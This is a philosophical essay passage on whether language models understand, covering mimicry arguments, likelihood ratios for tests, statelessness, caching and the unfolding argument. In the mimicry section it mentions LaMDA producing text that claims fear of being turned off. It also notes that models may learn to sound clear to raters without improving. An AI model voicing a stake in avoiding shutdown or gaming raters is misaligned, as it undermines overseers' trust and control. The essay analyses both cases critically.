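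Block considers basing functionalism on a universal psychology that covers every creature with a mind. But psychologists would first have to decide which creatures to study. Like other scientists, they could start with the obvious cases and revise the list as their theories improved, though Block sees no way to know whether this would succeed.

The choice between memory and calculation is especially awkward for Block, because relying entirely on memory produces the lookup table. Block wants to count the Martians as intelligent but not the table, yet a series of designs could lead from one to the other, each storing slightly more and calculating slightly less. As with McDermott's compiler, the lack of a sharp line proves little, but Block would still need to explain which loss of calculation matters for intelligence.

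### What counts as understanding fractions?

Suppose a teacher asks which is larger, 3/7 or 2/5. Anna finds a common denominator and compares 15/35 with 14/35. Ben divides and compares 0.43 with 0.40. A program looks up the answer in a table with a hundred million entries, one for every pair of fractions with numerators and denominators up to 100. All three answer 3/7.

On a coarse description, understanding fractions means having some internal state that leads from questions about fractions to the right answers. Anna, Ben and the table program all qualify, at least for numbers up to 100.

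A finer description requires internal states that represent the size of a fraction and that the system uses whenever size matters, whether it is comparing fractions, adding them or marking a point on a ruler. Suppose Anna carelessly adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops together and the bottoms together, and gets 2/5. She can tell this is wrong because 2/5 is less than the 1/2 she started with. Ben can do the same. The table program can't, even with a second table for sums. Its first table may correctly list 1/2 as larger than 2/5, but the program doesn't use that entry to check the sums in the second.

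A still finer description includes Anna's actual steps, such as finding a common denominator and remembering the 15 while she multiplies 2 by 7, as well as her speed and her usual slips. Ben doesn't fit this description either, but no teacher would conclude on that basis that he doesn't understand fractions.

| | Coarse: right answers | Middle: represents size and uses it in many tasks | Fine: follows Anna's steps |
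|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No |
| Table program | Yes, up to 100 | No | No |
| Language model | Yes, if its answers are right | Depends on its internal states | Almost certainly not |

The middle description fits ordinary judgements best, but choosing it for that reason alone would be circular. Polger and Shapiro link classifications to the explanations that use them, which suggests a better way to choose. If a teacher wants to know why a pupil can cope with unfamiliar problems, the middle description explains it. The coarse one only repeats that the pupil can, and most of the details in the fine one make no difference. A psychologist who studies children's slips would need the fine description, so the right level of detail depends partly on what someone wants to explain.

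A pocket calculator is one borderline case. It can store 3/7 as a decimal and use it to compare and add, but it can't use it to share out a cake. Whether it has a little understanding of 3/7 or none depends on how many uses the functional role includes.

### Seven features of a process

The seven features that Richardson and colleagues use to compare people and machines also set a standard between matching outputs and matching algorithms. Confusingly, they call a match on these features "strong equivalence", and rename Pylyshyn's stricter standard "hard equivalence". Two systems can match even if they produce the features in very different ways. The features are:

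- making many attempts and revising those that fail
- returning to the same problem on different occasions and building on earlier work
- tolerating uncertainty and noticing when a problem is badly posed
- letting the material, such as a proof or a canvas, change the course of the work
- judging which problems and moves are worth pursuing
- answering to others who challenge the work
- changing through practice, as an apprentice becomes a craftsman

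Describing a system by its cycle of trial, resistance and revision avoids the chauvinism of the most fine-grained descriptions. Richardson and colleagues see the same cycle in a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site.

Richardson and colleagues rated nine kinds of AI system, from early prompting methods to coding agents and programs that automate research. All nine make and discard attempts, at least on hard problems, and coding agents change their plans when a test fails. But none decides what problem is worth solving, because a person always sets the goal. Deployed systems also don't change through their own work, since their parameters normally stay fixed between releases. The researchers consider some other features merely apparent. When similar agents debate, for example, they change their answers mainly because they drift towards agreement, not because of the arguments. The ratings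 are the researchers' judgements about idealised types of system. Tests they propose could check these judgements, for example by giving a system a related problem in a later session after deleting its notes from the first.

That test relies on a questionable distinction. Richardson and colleagues say an agent that resumes a task by reading its notes only appears to build on earlier work. Yet they count the trails of foraging animals as an example of the same feature, and describe a slime mould's trail as memory stored in its environment. They could reply that the trail is part of how the animals solve the problem, but an agent's notes seem to be part of how it solves problems too.

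A more basic objection is that several of the features belong to inquiry, the activity of finding things out, rather than to understanding. Richardson and colleagues use "intelligence" for an activity and explicitly not for "a stored competence", but understanding seems to be such a competence. Anna understands fractions even while she is asleep. She understands them even though she doesn't choose her homework problems and may solve them at the first attempt. Someone whose brain injury prevents new memories would learn nothing from one session to the next, but could still understand the fractions he learned at school.

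Other features are relevant to understanding, such as noticing when a question leaves out necessary information. If a teacher asks whether half a pizza is more than a third of a pizza, a pupil who understands fractions may point out that the answer depends on the sizes of the pizzas. A system that reliably notices such gaps in unfamiliar questions gives some evidence that it understands fractions, even if it never chooses its own problems.

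## When is similar behaviour good evidence of a similar inner cause?

A teacher can't observe whether the pupil who mentions the sizes of the pizzas understands fractions, so she has to infer it from what the pupil says. If a language model makes the same remark, this inference is less clearly sound, because something other than understanding might have produced the remark.

### How people know about other minds

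In 1865 the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave an argument for believing that other people have feelings. When you burn your hand, you feel pain and then cry out. When somebody else burns her hand, you observe only the burn and the cry. Mill argued that, because her body and behaviour are like yours, you can infer that a feeling like yours connects the two. Philosophers call this the argument from analogy. You could argue in the same way that someone who explains a proof as you would has understood it as you did. The usual objection is that the argument generalises from a single case, your own, which is like concluding that every parcel in a huge warehouse contains a teapot because the one you opened did.

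Many philosophers therefore prefer inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Suppose a cook finds a good substitute for a missing ingredient, notices a misprint in the recipe and turns the oven down when the crust browns too fast. Understanding the recipe would explain all three, whereas luck or rote learning would need a separate story for each. But the inference is weak if a rival explanation is about as good. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) considers a machine whose behaviour matches a conscious person's on every measure. Consciousness might best explain that behaviour, but anyone who thinks consciousness requires a particular biology could find it just as simple to suppose that the machine runs a very sophisticated simulation.

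Shared anatomy and ancestry strengthen both arguments. Other people have brains like yours, which grew from similar genes, so your own case is a better guide to theirs than it would be if they were built differently. Anyone who claimed that you understand fractions but your sister only seems to would also have to explain how two such similar brains produce the same answers in such different ways. In Undark's interview *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a similar point about animals, whose nervous systems and evolutionary history partly match ours.

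### Aliens and robots

Dummett's Martian shares neither anatomy nor ancestry with us, but Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that we should start by assuming that such visitors are conscious. They imagine aliens who cooperate over long distances, exchange complex signals and fly spacecraft at least as good as ours. They suppose that such sophisticated behaviour has evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If only humans were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if the Earth were at the centre of the universe. We should drop the assumption if, for example, the aliens turned out to be made of solid wood. A similar assumption about understanding seems at least as reasonable, because it would be very odd if, of all the species that built spacecraft,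 only ours understood them.

Schwitzgebel and Pober do not make the same assumption about robots designed to imitate people. They accept that if an alien and a robot were alike in everything that consciousness depends on, both or neither would be conscious. But nobody knows what consciousness depends on, so differences in how the two came to behave as they do can justify different beliefs about them. Doctors use a patient's history as evidence in the same way. If an unvaccinated adult has measles antibodies, a doctor can conclude that the patient has had measles. In a vaccinated adult, the same result is no evidence of past infection, because the vaccine would have produced the antibodies anyway.

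### How much should a test change someone's mind?

Probability theory shows how much a system's history can matter. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule for updating is

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 200 understand some subject and 800 don't. A system picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of understanding it, or odds of 1 to 4. All the systems take a test, and 90 per cent of those that understand the subject pass, as do 45 per cent of those that don't. So 540 systems pass, of which 180 understand the subject, and the probability that a system which passes understands it is 180/540, or about 33 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 90/45 = 2, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 1 to 2.

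Now suppose that developers have trained all these systems to imitate people who understand the subject, and that 85 per cent of the systems without understanding pass as a result. The 180 systems that understand still pass, but so do 680 that don't. The probability that a system that passes understands the subject is now 180 out of 860, or about 21 per cent, so passing is almost no evidence of understanding. Failing is also weaker evidence that a system lacks understanding. Only 4 per cent of the systems that failed in the original case had understanding, compared with 14 per cent of those that fail after this training.

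A better test would be one where imitation is little help. Suppose the 540 systems that passed the original test now take a test like this, and 80 per cent of those with understanding pass but only 10 per cent of the others do. Then 144 systems with understanding and 36 without would pass, so the probability that a passing system has understanding would rise from 33 to 80 per cent. More of the systems with understanding fail this test than failed the original, but passing it is much stronger evidence of understanding because so few of the others pass.

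In practice, nobody can sort 1,000 systems in advance into those that understand and those that don't, so people have to estimate these percentages, and their estimates differ widely. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a model of this kind for consciousness. The probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 1 per cent to roughly 80 per cent, depending on which theories of consciousness they favoured and how they read the evidence. They stress that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not a measurement. Their model also gives more weight to evidence about a system's detailed internal organisation than to evidence from its surface behaviour.

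### Tests that share a weakness

Many weak tests can add up to strong evidence, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. If a system passed ten such tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2^10 = 1,024. This would raise odds of 1 to 4 to 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, in the sense that a system without understanding which passes one is no more likely than before to pass the next. Suppose instead that the 360 systems without understanding passed the original test because its questions and answers were in their training data. If the other nine tests came from the same websites, these systems will pass them too. Even if all 180 systems with understanding also pass every time, they are still only a third of the total after ten tests.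 The correct rule is

ratio for both tests = ratio for test 1 × ratio for test 2 among systems that passed test 1.

In this example, the last ratio is 1, so the second test adds nothing.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe and want. Researchers gave GPT-4 a large set of tasks collected from earlier publications, and critics pointed out that many of them were probably in its training data. Passing twenty such tasks would be much weaker evidence than passing one task of each of several unrelated kinds. Other researchers wrote new tasks, which removes this weakness but may leave others, such as a familiar format. Shieber's statistical bound limits how often a machine can pass by luck, so it doesn't address passing by imitation.

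### Imitation as a rival explanation

When a gopher snake shakes its tail in dry brush, it sounds like a rattlesnake, though its bite isn't venomous. The sound protects it because predators have learned to avoid rattlesnakes. Schwitzgebel and Pober use cases like this to define mimicry. A mimic has some feature because an audience treats the same feature in something else, the model, as a sign of a further trait. Here the audience is the predators, the model is the rattlesnake, and the further trait is venom. A cloud that looks like a dog isn't a mimic, because its shape has nothing to do with how anyone reacts to dogs.

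Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that when a mimic copies a feature, the feature is not by itself a good reason to think the mimic has the trait it normally indicates. A toy says "hello" because children take the word as a greeting, and nobody infers that the toy means to greet them. Schwitzgebel and Pober think many AI systems are mimics in this sense. ChatGPT says that Sacramento is the capital of California because its developers trained it to match human writing for human readers. When a person writes that sentence, it is good evidence that she knows the fact, but they hold that the same sentence from ChatGPT doesn't establish such knowledge without further argument.

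Their main reason is that the first stage of training rewards a model only for matching human text. If people had written different things about California, the model would say something different, even if California were the same. But the same is true of most people. Someone who has never been to California knows its capital from books and teachers, and if they had all said Los Angeles, she would say so too. Schwitzgebel and Pober contrast language models with a child who learns a new word while looking at the object it names. That difference is real, but adults also learned much of what they know about history and distant places only through words.

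The argument also weakens as training relies less on imitation. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that models are no longer pure mimics, because later training can reward correct answers and successful actions. They still think imitation is the main reason models produce text that people can interpret, but they would drop the argument for a system that learned mainly by engaging with the world. If a coding agent was rewarded only when its programs worked, for example, we have less reason to attribute its success to copying than if it was rewarded for resembling a programmer.

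Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a similar problem in an essay on animal and machine sentience (the capacity to feel), available in YFile (2023), York University's news site. They discuss LaMDA, a language model that, in a conversation with the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, produced text claiming a deep fear of being turned off. Such a claim from a person is evidence of fear, but LaMDA's training data contained countless descriptions of fear that people find believable, and its developers had designed it to write what a person might write. Andrews and Birch call this "gaming", and stress that it requires no intention to deceive. Even a model that kept changing the subject from soldering irons to its own misery might be gaming, partly because their essay describes such a model and would soon be in the training data.

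Systems can also game non-verbal markers of sentience. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. It registers the pressure and produces an expression modelled on a typical person's. Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker offers no evidence of sentience once a system can game it. Taken literally, this is too strong, because if 90 per cent of systems with understanding pass a test and 85 per cent of those without it also pass, passing is still weak evidence of understanding. But they are right that the evidence can become very weak. Nobody has trained octopuses or crabs on human behaviour, so if one nurses its wounds and gives up something it likes to avoid an injury, it isn't doing so because people find this convincing.

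A third version of the argument concerns the people who judge. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls a system "anthropomimetic" if its design reliably leads users to treat it as human. He points out that the original ChatGPT was new because its developers had tuned the model for conversation and made it available to everybody, not because the model was a major advance in raw ability. In a survey he cites of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, roughly a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. If the design would have produced such beliefs whether or not they were true, they are weak evidence. This is a problem for Cappelen and Dever, who rely heavily on the experience of hundreds of millions of users. But explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false, and Shevlin thinks that language models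 may have beliefs in a limited, graded sense.

### Do these arguments apply to understanding?

Schwitzgebel and Pober write about consciousness, and Andrews and Birch about sentience. Their arguments apply only partly to understanding, because understanding, like intelligence, is often harder to fake than pain. An actor can play a chess grandmaster in a film because the script supplies the moves, but in a real tournament he would have to find good moves himself or get outside help, as Jones did. A mimic needs more of the actual ability when the audience can check the performance more closely.

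Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly remark that the obvious way to act reliably as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. They include linguistic understanding among the things a demanding audience might force a mimic to acquire. There is no comparable argument for consciousness that most experts accept, since nobody has shown which tasks, if any, require it. Mimicry is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that a model understands algebra than to doubt that it feels afraid.

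How much imitation weakens the evidence from similar behaviour depends on what understanding is. If understanding is a matter of abilities, as Ryle thought, a system that imitates every relevant ability has acquired understanding. If it also requires suitable internal representations, imitation may produce the right answers without them.

Most audiences aren't very demanding. A phrase such as "I see what you mean" is as easy to imitate as a cry of pain, and so is a standard textbook explanation, because the training data contains many versions of it. If developers reward explanations that raters find clear, a model may learn to sound clear without getting better at finding the flaw in an argument. A correct answer to an unfamiliar problem is harder to produce by imitation, especially when each further question depends on the previous answer.

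### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro (2026) describes how people can dismiss a machine's successes as imitation whatever it does. They decide in advance that some kind of thing can't be intelligent. When it then does something they would count as evidence of intelligence in anything else, they call it imitation, so no evidence could ever change their minds.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry as a teenager. In 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her about the classics to find out whether she could have written the poems, and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still declared that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and is not likening the wrongs done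 to enslaved people to anything at stake in the debate about AI.

Gilestro therefore asks sceptics at what point they would concede that a language model is doing more than mimicking. He requires their answer to meet three conditions:

- It has to describe a test that somebody could actually run, so "genuine understanding" won't do.
- The same result has to count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.
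- The sceptic has to name the test before seeing the results, and promise to accept them.

For example, a sceptic might agree to change her mind if a model reads the rules of a newly invented card game, plays it well, explains why certain moves are bad and notices when an extra rule makes the game impossible to win. People who credit models with understanding should likewise say which failures would change their minds. Otherwise they can explain away every error, as Cappelen and Dever risk doing.

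It is a mistake to assign a likelihood ratio of 1 to every possible test. Gilestro argues that positing a hidden "essence" of intelligence that affects neither a system's behaviour nor its internal mechanisms would have this result, because all the evidence would be equally probable with or without it. Schwitzgebel and Pober avoid this mistake. They claim only that imitation weakens certain kinds of evidence, and they say what sort of training would remove their objection. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a related criticism of two common ways of explaining away the apparent minds of language models, arguing that both are inconclusive and tend to assume what they are meant to prove.

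Researchers can reasonably ask whether a model saw a particular problem in its training data, and they can check. But it isn't reasonable to attribute every success to memory regardless of what they find. Gilestro describes a system based on Google's Gemini that worked through 700 open conjectures from a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. It found new solutions to five, which mathematicians verified, and its developers searched its reasoning for signs of unintended copying. Anyone who attributes all of these results to copying would need to identify what the system copied.

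The comparison with Wheatley has limits. Jefferson had no plausible account of how someone could write such poems without being a poet, but sceptics about language models have a rival explanation, since everybody agrees that developers trained the models on human text. Sceptics can also interpret the same exam result differently in a person and a machine without being prejudiced, because a law graduate who passes the bar exam has not read millions of pages of exam answers. A doctor likewise interprets the same antibodies differently in two patients.

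It can also be fair to change the criteria. Suppose someone once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue, a narrow system, did it, she learned that she had underestimated how often systems without general intelligence pass that test, and she should now say so. Changing the criteria becomes suspicious only if she says the same about every test as soon as a machine passes it.

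Gilestro accepts that a system's history is evidence. He imagines that a language model arrived as a sealed box on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal representations but no record of its training. He thinks many people would be more willing to call it intelligent. Their reaction may be reasonable, because people who didn't know about the training would have less reason to suspect imitation. The dispute is over how much the history should still count once researchers have a lot of other evidence about a system's behaviour and internal process.

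Gilestro's argument is also about intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, including new ones. He allows that someone might call a model intelligent in this sense and still deny that it understands anything, but he asks them to say what else understanding requires and what evidence would reveal it.

### Lessons from animal research

Psychologists have argued about animals in this way for more than a century. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. His dog, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony first do this by accident while looking out through the railings, then perfect it over weeks of trial and error. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might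 have thought that Tony understood latches. As with the language models, knowing how the behaviour came about changes what we can infer from it.

Morgan's canon is a useful reminder to look for simpler explanations, but we still need to weigh them against the alternatives. A simple mechanism may be able to produce a behaviour yet make it much less probable than a more complex one would. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. Behaviourists went further and banned all talk of animals' mental states. According to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?*, researchers now regard this ban as too restrictive, if not simply wrong. The article cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who argued that apes' political manoeuvring is best explained by an ability to work out what other apes believe and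 intend.

De Waal called the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", ruling out humanlike mental abilities in animals whatever the evidence. He argued that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. Gilestro thinks this lesson extends to machines, and that their behaviour should at least count as evidence. It should, but de Waal's argument depends on the species being related. Chimpanzees and humans inherited much of their brains from a common ancestor, so they are unlikely to have evolved separate mechanisms for the same behaviour. A language model learns from human text but doesn't inherit a human brain, so we have no similar reason to expect the same mechanism.

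The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for another mistake, comparing animals with an exaggerated picture of human thought. People rely on rules of thumb and familiar patterns much of the time, so an animal or machine that does the same may be more like us than critics suppose. Gilestro sees a similar double standard when people treat an early language model's failure to count the letters in "strawberry" as decisive. The task was awkward for the model because it received tokens, not letters. People have limits too, and most can't multiply 347 by 892 in their heads.

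The best animal experiments avoid both mistakes by using situations where rival explanations predict different behaviour. Gilestro, who studies insects, describes one that Olli Loukola and colleagues published in 2017. Bumblebees watched a trained bee roll a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. When the observers were tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the trained bee move one further away. A bee that copied exactly would have gone to the further ball, so the result counts strongly against exact copying and suggests that the bees had learned something about the goal.

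The bees' behaviour doesn't show how much they had learned. A bee might simply associate a ball on the target with sugar and prefer a short trip, without understanding why the ball has to move. To test this, researchers could block the path of the nearest ball and see whether an untrained observer bee goes straight to another ball or keeps pushing the blocked one.

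## Is a stateless, pattern-based, high-dimensional process the wrong kind for understanding?

The bumblebee experiment used behaviour to narrow down an unknown process. Engineers already know a lot about the process that produces a language model's text, and some sceptics think this knowledge shows that the model can't understand anything. They object that a language model is stateless (it keeps nothing from one request to the next), that it only matches patterns, or that it contains nothing but huge lists of numbers. Each description is partly true, but none of them rules out understanding.

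### What carries over from one message to the next

Suppose you tell a chatbot that your sister is allergic to nuts and ask what cake to bake for her. It suggests a lemon cake. You then ask, "Can I put marzipan on it?" A good answer has to connect marzipan with almonds, and almonds with the allergy in your first message.

When your first message arrives, the software adds the developer's instructions and cuts the text into tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how the network then processes them. As each token passes through the network's layers, components called attention heads compute two lists of numbers for it, a key that works like a label and a value that holds the information. The server stores both in a cache. For each later token, the head computes a third list, the query, compares it with the stored keys and adds in the values whose keys match best.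 This is how your sister's allergy can affect a word the model produces much later. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 8 heads of this kind in each of its 80 layers, so a token that follows 100 others draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links. Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about 8 million.

Replying to you doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Conversation state*, describes each request as "independent and stateless". So when you ask a follow-up question, the model has to receive the whole conversation again as text, with the new question at the end.

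The server may not have to process the whole conversation again for each reply. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, when a programmer turns caching on, the company's servers store the results of earlier processing for five minutes by default, and each use restarts that period. If you reply within that time, the server processes only the newest tokens, but if you wait half an hour, it starts again from the beginning.

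Caching saves time and money but doesn't change the result. A token's keys and values depend only on the parameters, that token and the tokens before it, so adding a new question at the end doesn't change them. Computing them again would give the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences that may occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen. But if you change "nuts" to "eggs" in your first message, the server has to process everything from that word onwards again.

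Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can persist too. Anthropic's newer models keep earlier reasoning by default, but when the user sends another message, some older ones drop the reasoning and keep only the answer.

### Understanding without memory

A sceptic might argue that understanding a conversation requires following it, which a system that starts from nothing at every request can't do. Jonathan Birch has made a related argument about consciousness. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his comparison with British patients who see a different doctor at every appointment. He imagines a doctor telling a patient that she will have the same doctor next time, because his successor will receive a full transcript. Birch thinks the doctor's claim is obviously wrong, and that the companion who seems present throughout a chatbot conversation is an illusion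 for a similar reason.

Even if Birch is right about companions, the argument about understanding fails. The new doctor isn't the old one, but she can read that the patient is allergic to penicillin and prescribe something else. She understands the case without having met the patient. Similarly, a model might understand your conversation afresh each time it processes the text.

People who can't form new memories can still understand fractions and follow a conversation. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison forgot visitors soon after they left the room, but he could still talk with them and solve crosswords. He differs from a language model in that he could keep a remark in mind while he attended to it, whereas between messages the server running a model can delete everything except the text. A closer case would be someone who forgot the conversation after each of her replies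 and reread a transcript before the next. She would be very slow, but she would have to understand the transcript to give sensible answers.

A model with fixed parameters can't learn as people do. Even Molaison got better with practice at tracing a shape in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes what a model has stored in its parameters from the text in its current request and from external stores such as files and databases. If a coding agent discovers on Monday that a test fails because the server's clock is wrong, it can use the discovery on Tuesday only if it is in a file or in the text the agent receives. This limits what the agent can come to understand over time, but it doesn't show that the agent understood nothing on Monday.

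Written steps serve as memory within a single task as well. One forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. People have similar limits. To multiply 347 by 892 on paper, they write 694, 31,230 and 277,600, and add these to get 309,524. A model can do the same by writing the partial results as tokens, which later passes take as input.

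Teachers don't say that pupils who need paper to multiply don't really understand multiplication, though one could raise this objection about any system that needs it. The three numbers are useful only to somebody who knows where they came from and what to do with them. A model's written steps can still work as memory, even though they are imperfect evidence of its process because they don't always match how it reached its answer.

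### Which entity are you talking to?

If something understands your question about marzipan, it isn't obvious what. Chalmers considers several candidates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), and Congdon sets out the problems with the simplest ones in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). The model is just a set of numbers, which do nothing until a computer uses them. A particular piece of hardware isn't a good candidate either, because it handles parts of many conversations at once, and yours can move to another machine without your noticing.

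Another candidate is what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, which is one model running through one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. He compares it to the shopping cart on a website. The cart may run on many computers, but you can put a book in it and find the book there later. But some products switch models mid-conversation, for example when a question needs longer reasoning. For these cases Chalmers proposes a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

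Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance even when the model changes. They argue that attention connects the steps of a conversation far more richly than a transcript could, and they think Birch overlooks this. Their description of attention is right, but it only partly answers Birch. If the server has deleted the cache, only the transcript and the unchanged parameters link back to the earlier processing, which is roughly what Birch said. A better reply is that the same model can rebuild the same internal states from these. Birch's second doctor has a different brain from the first, so she may read the notes quite differently. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* suggests that a fair comparison would give her the first doctor's exact brain and history, and it is then much less clear that nothing important has persisted.

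Whether we attribute understanding to the model or to a single conversation matters more in some cases than in others. If a model understands fractions, its parameters give it that ability, and every conversation starts with it. But if you tell the model that your sister can't eat marzipan, only your conversation contains that information. It would be misleading to say that the model understands your sister's problem, since the same model is talking to thousands of other people who have never mentioned her.

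### Does understanding need loops?

Statelessness can also mean that information never returns to an earlier layer within a single forward pass. Engineers call such a network feedforward, and one with loops recurrent. Brains are full of loops, so a sceptic may think that a forward pass lacks something essential to understanding. The whole system has a loop, because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, but the sceptic may reply that a loop through written text isn't the right kind.

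Loops may matter less than they seem to. For example, suppose a network receives four digits, each 0 or 1, and has to determine whether the number of 1s is odd. A recurrent network can do this with one memory unit that flips whenever a 1 arrives. A feedforward network can use a chain of four units, each combining the previous unit's result with the next digit. The two networks give the same output for all 16 possible sequences, such as "odd" for 1011. For a hundred digits, the chain needs a hundred units, while the recurrent network still needs only one memory unit.

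Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, generalise this idea. They point out that a feedforward network can match the outputs of any recurrent network as closely as anyone likes, and they call the conversion unfolding. In practice, engineers have built networks of both kinds that play Atari video games better than people do. Doerig and colleagues use unfolding against theories on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts are connected, such as integrated information theory. On that theory a feedforward network is never conscious. Their argument has four premises:

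1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on what people report.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their inner workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some inner feature indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

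They conclude that these theories are either false or untestable. If both systems are conscious, the theories are wrong about the feedforward one. If only the recurrent one is conscious, no experiment could show it.

Supporters of integrated information theory accept the second premise, but *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) concludes the opposite, that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does. Others think the match is less complete than it sounds. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022), unfolded networks tend to behave differently from the originals when interfered with. Unfolding a network the size of a human brain might also take more than astronomical resources, even for a few hundred milliseconds of activity. This is a practical problem, like the one Shieber found for Block's table, and doesn't affect the logical point.

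The unfolding argument is about consciousness, and it can't simply be applied to understanding. If matching outputs were enough, Block's table would understand too, since it also has no loops. The chain and the table both remove the loop, but each unit in the chain still represents whether the count so far is odd, and the next unit uses that information. A table of 16 answers contains no such state. Doerig and colleagues similarly note that their argument doesn't affect theories on which consciousness depends on making information available to many parts of the brain at once, because a feedforward network can still do this. A functionalist who thinks understanding requires the right representations can therefore accept the chain and reject the table. The lack of loops doesn't by itself rule out understanding.

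### Parrots and prediction

In 2021 Bender and three colleagues, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, described language models as "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means random, and refers to how the software draws each word. Lin explains that the phrase was shorthand for a broad criticism of ever larger models, which covered the sources of their training data and the harm that humanlike text might do. The claim that models stitch together words without reference to meaning was only one part of that criticism. Later writers often used the phrase as if it fully described language models.

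The charge is partly true, since models learn by predicting text and memorise some passages word for word. But Millière and Buckner point to evidence that models also produce text not in their training data.

A more serious version of the charge is that models can only fill gaps between familiar examples. If you know the temperature at nine and eleven o'clock, you can make a good guess about ten (interpolation), but the same method may be useless for midnight (extrapolation). If a model solves problems only when they closely resemble its training examples, that is a good reason to doubt that it understands them. But researchers have to show that a particular model has this limitation on a particular task, because it doesn't follow from the model having learned by prediction.

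Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model can't reason because developers trained it to predict tokens and that is therefore all it does. People who argue this way overlook later training, which rewards other things, such as helpful answers. They also mistake what training rewards for a full description of what the trained system does. Natural selection rewards only leaving descendants, but nobody concludes from this that people can't do algebra. Likewise, saying that a model predicts the digits after "347 × 892 =" doesn't tell us how it gets them.

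This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it doesn't show that any model reasons, because a lookup table could also predict the next token.

The online essay *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* makes the bolder claim that if any machine that does either of two jobs could easily be used to do the other, it is meaningless to ask which one a machine is "really" doing. It would be silly to deny that a phone running Google Maps finds the shortest route to the pub just because it only lights up dots on a screen. One reader objected that some programs can only play chess, and that it is meaningful to say such a program isn't really thinking strategically, because this is a claim about its process.

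The objection is right. The essay's rule works well for tasks defined by their results, such as adding or finding a route. The constitutive question is whether understanding is such a task, so the rule can't settle it.

### Rules and patterns

Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about whether thinking is pattern-based long before language models existed. On the classical view, thinking means applying rules to symbols, much as a program does. In the 1980s, connectionists proposed that it works more like a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to produce the past tense of English verbs. They didn't give it the rule "add -ed", but it made mistakes like "comed", as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that the network also made mistakes no child would make, such as giving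 "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general objection in 1988. Anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". They called this systematicity and explained it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that people can rearrange. A network that merely associates ideas has no such parts, so it might learn one of the sentences without the other. They added that a network could be wired to process symbols by rules, but it would then only implement the classical view in a new kind of hardware.

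Suppose a network represents Jerry as (1, 0) and Paul as (0, 1). If it just adds the two together, "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" both become (1, 1), which doesn't show who loves whom. If it instead uses the first two places for the person who loves and the last two for the person who is loved, the sentences become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The connectionist Paul Smolensky developed a more general version of this method. Fodor replied that the classical view explains why people's abilities have to be systematic, while a network could just as easily use a code that isn't. This is a reasonable objection to networks as a theory of the human mind. It is much less of a problem for the claim that a particular network understands something, because training may have given that network a systematic code even if it didn't have to.

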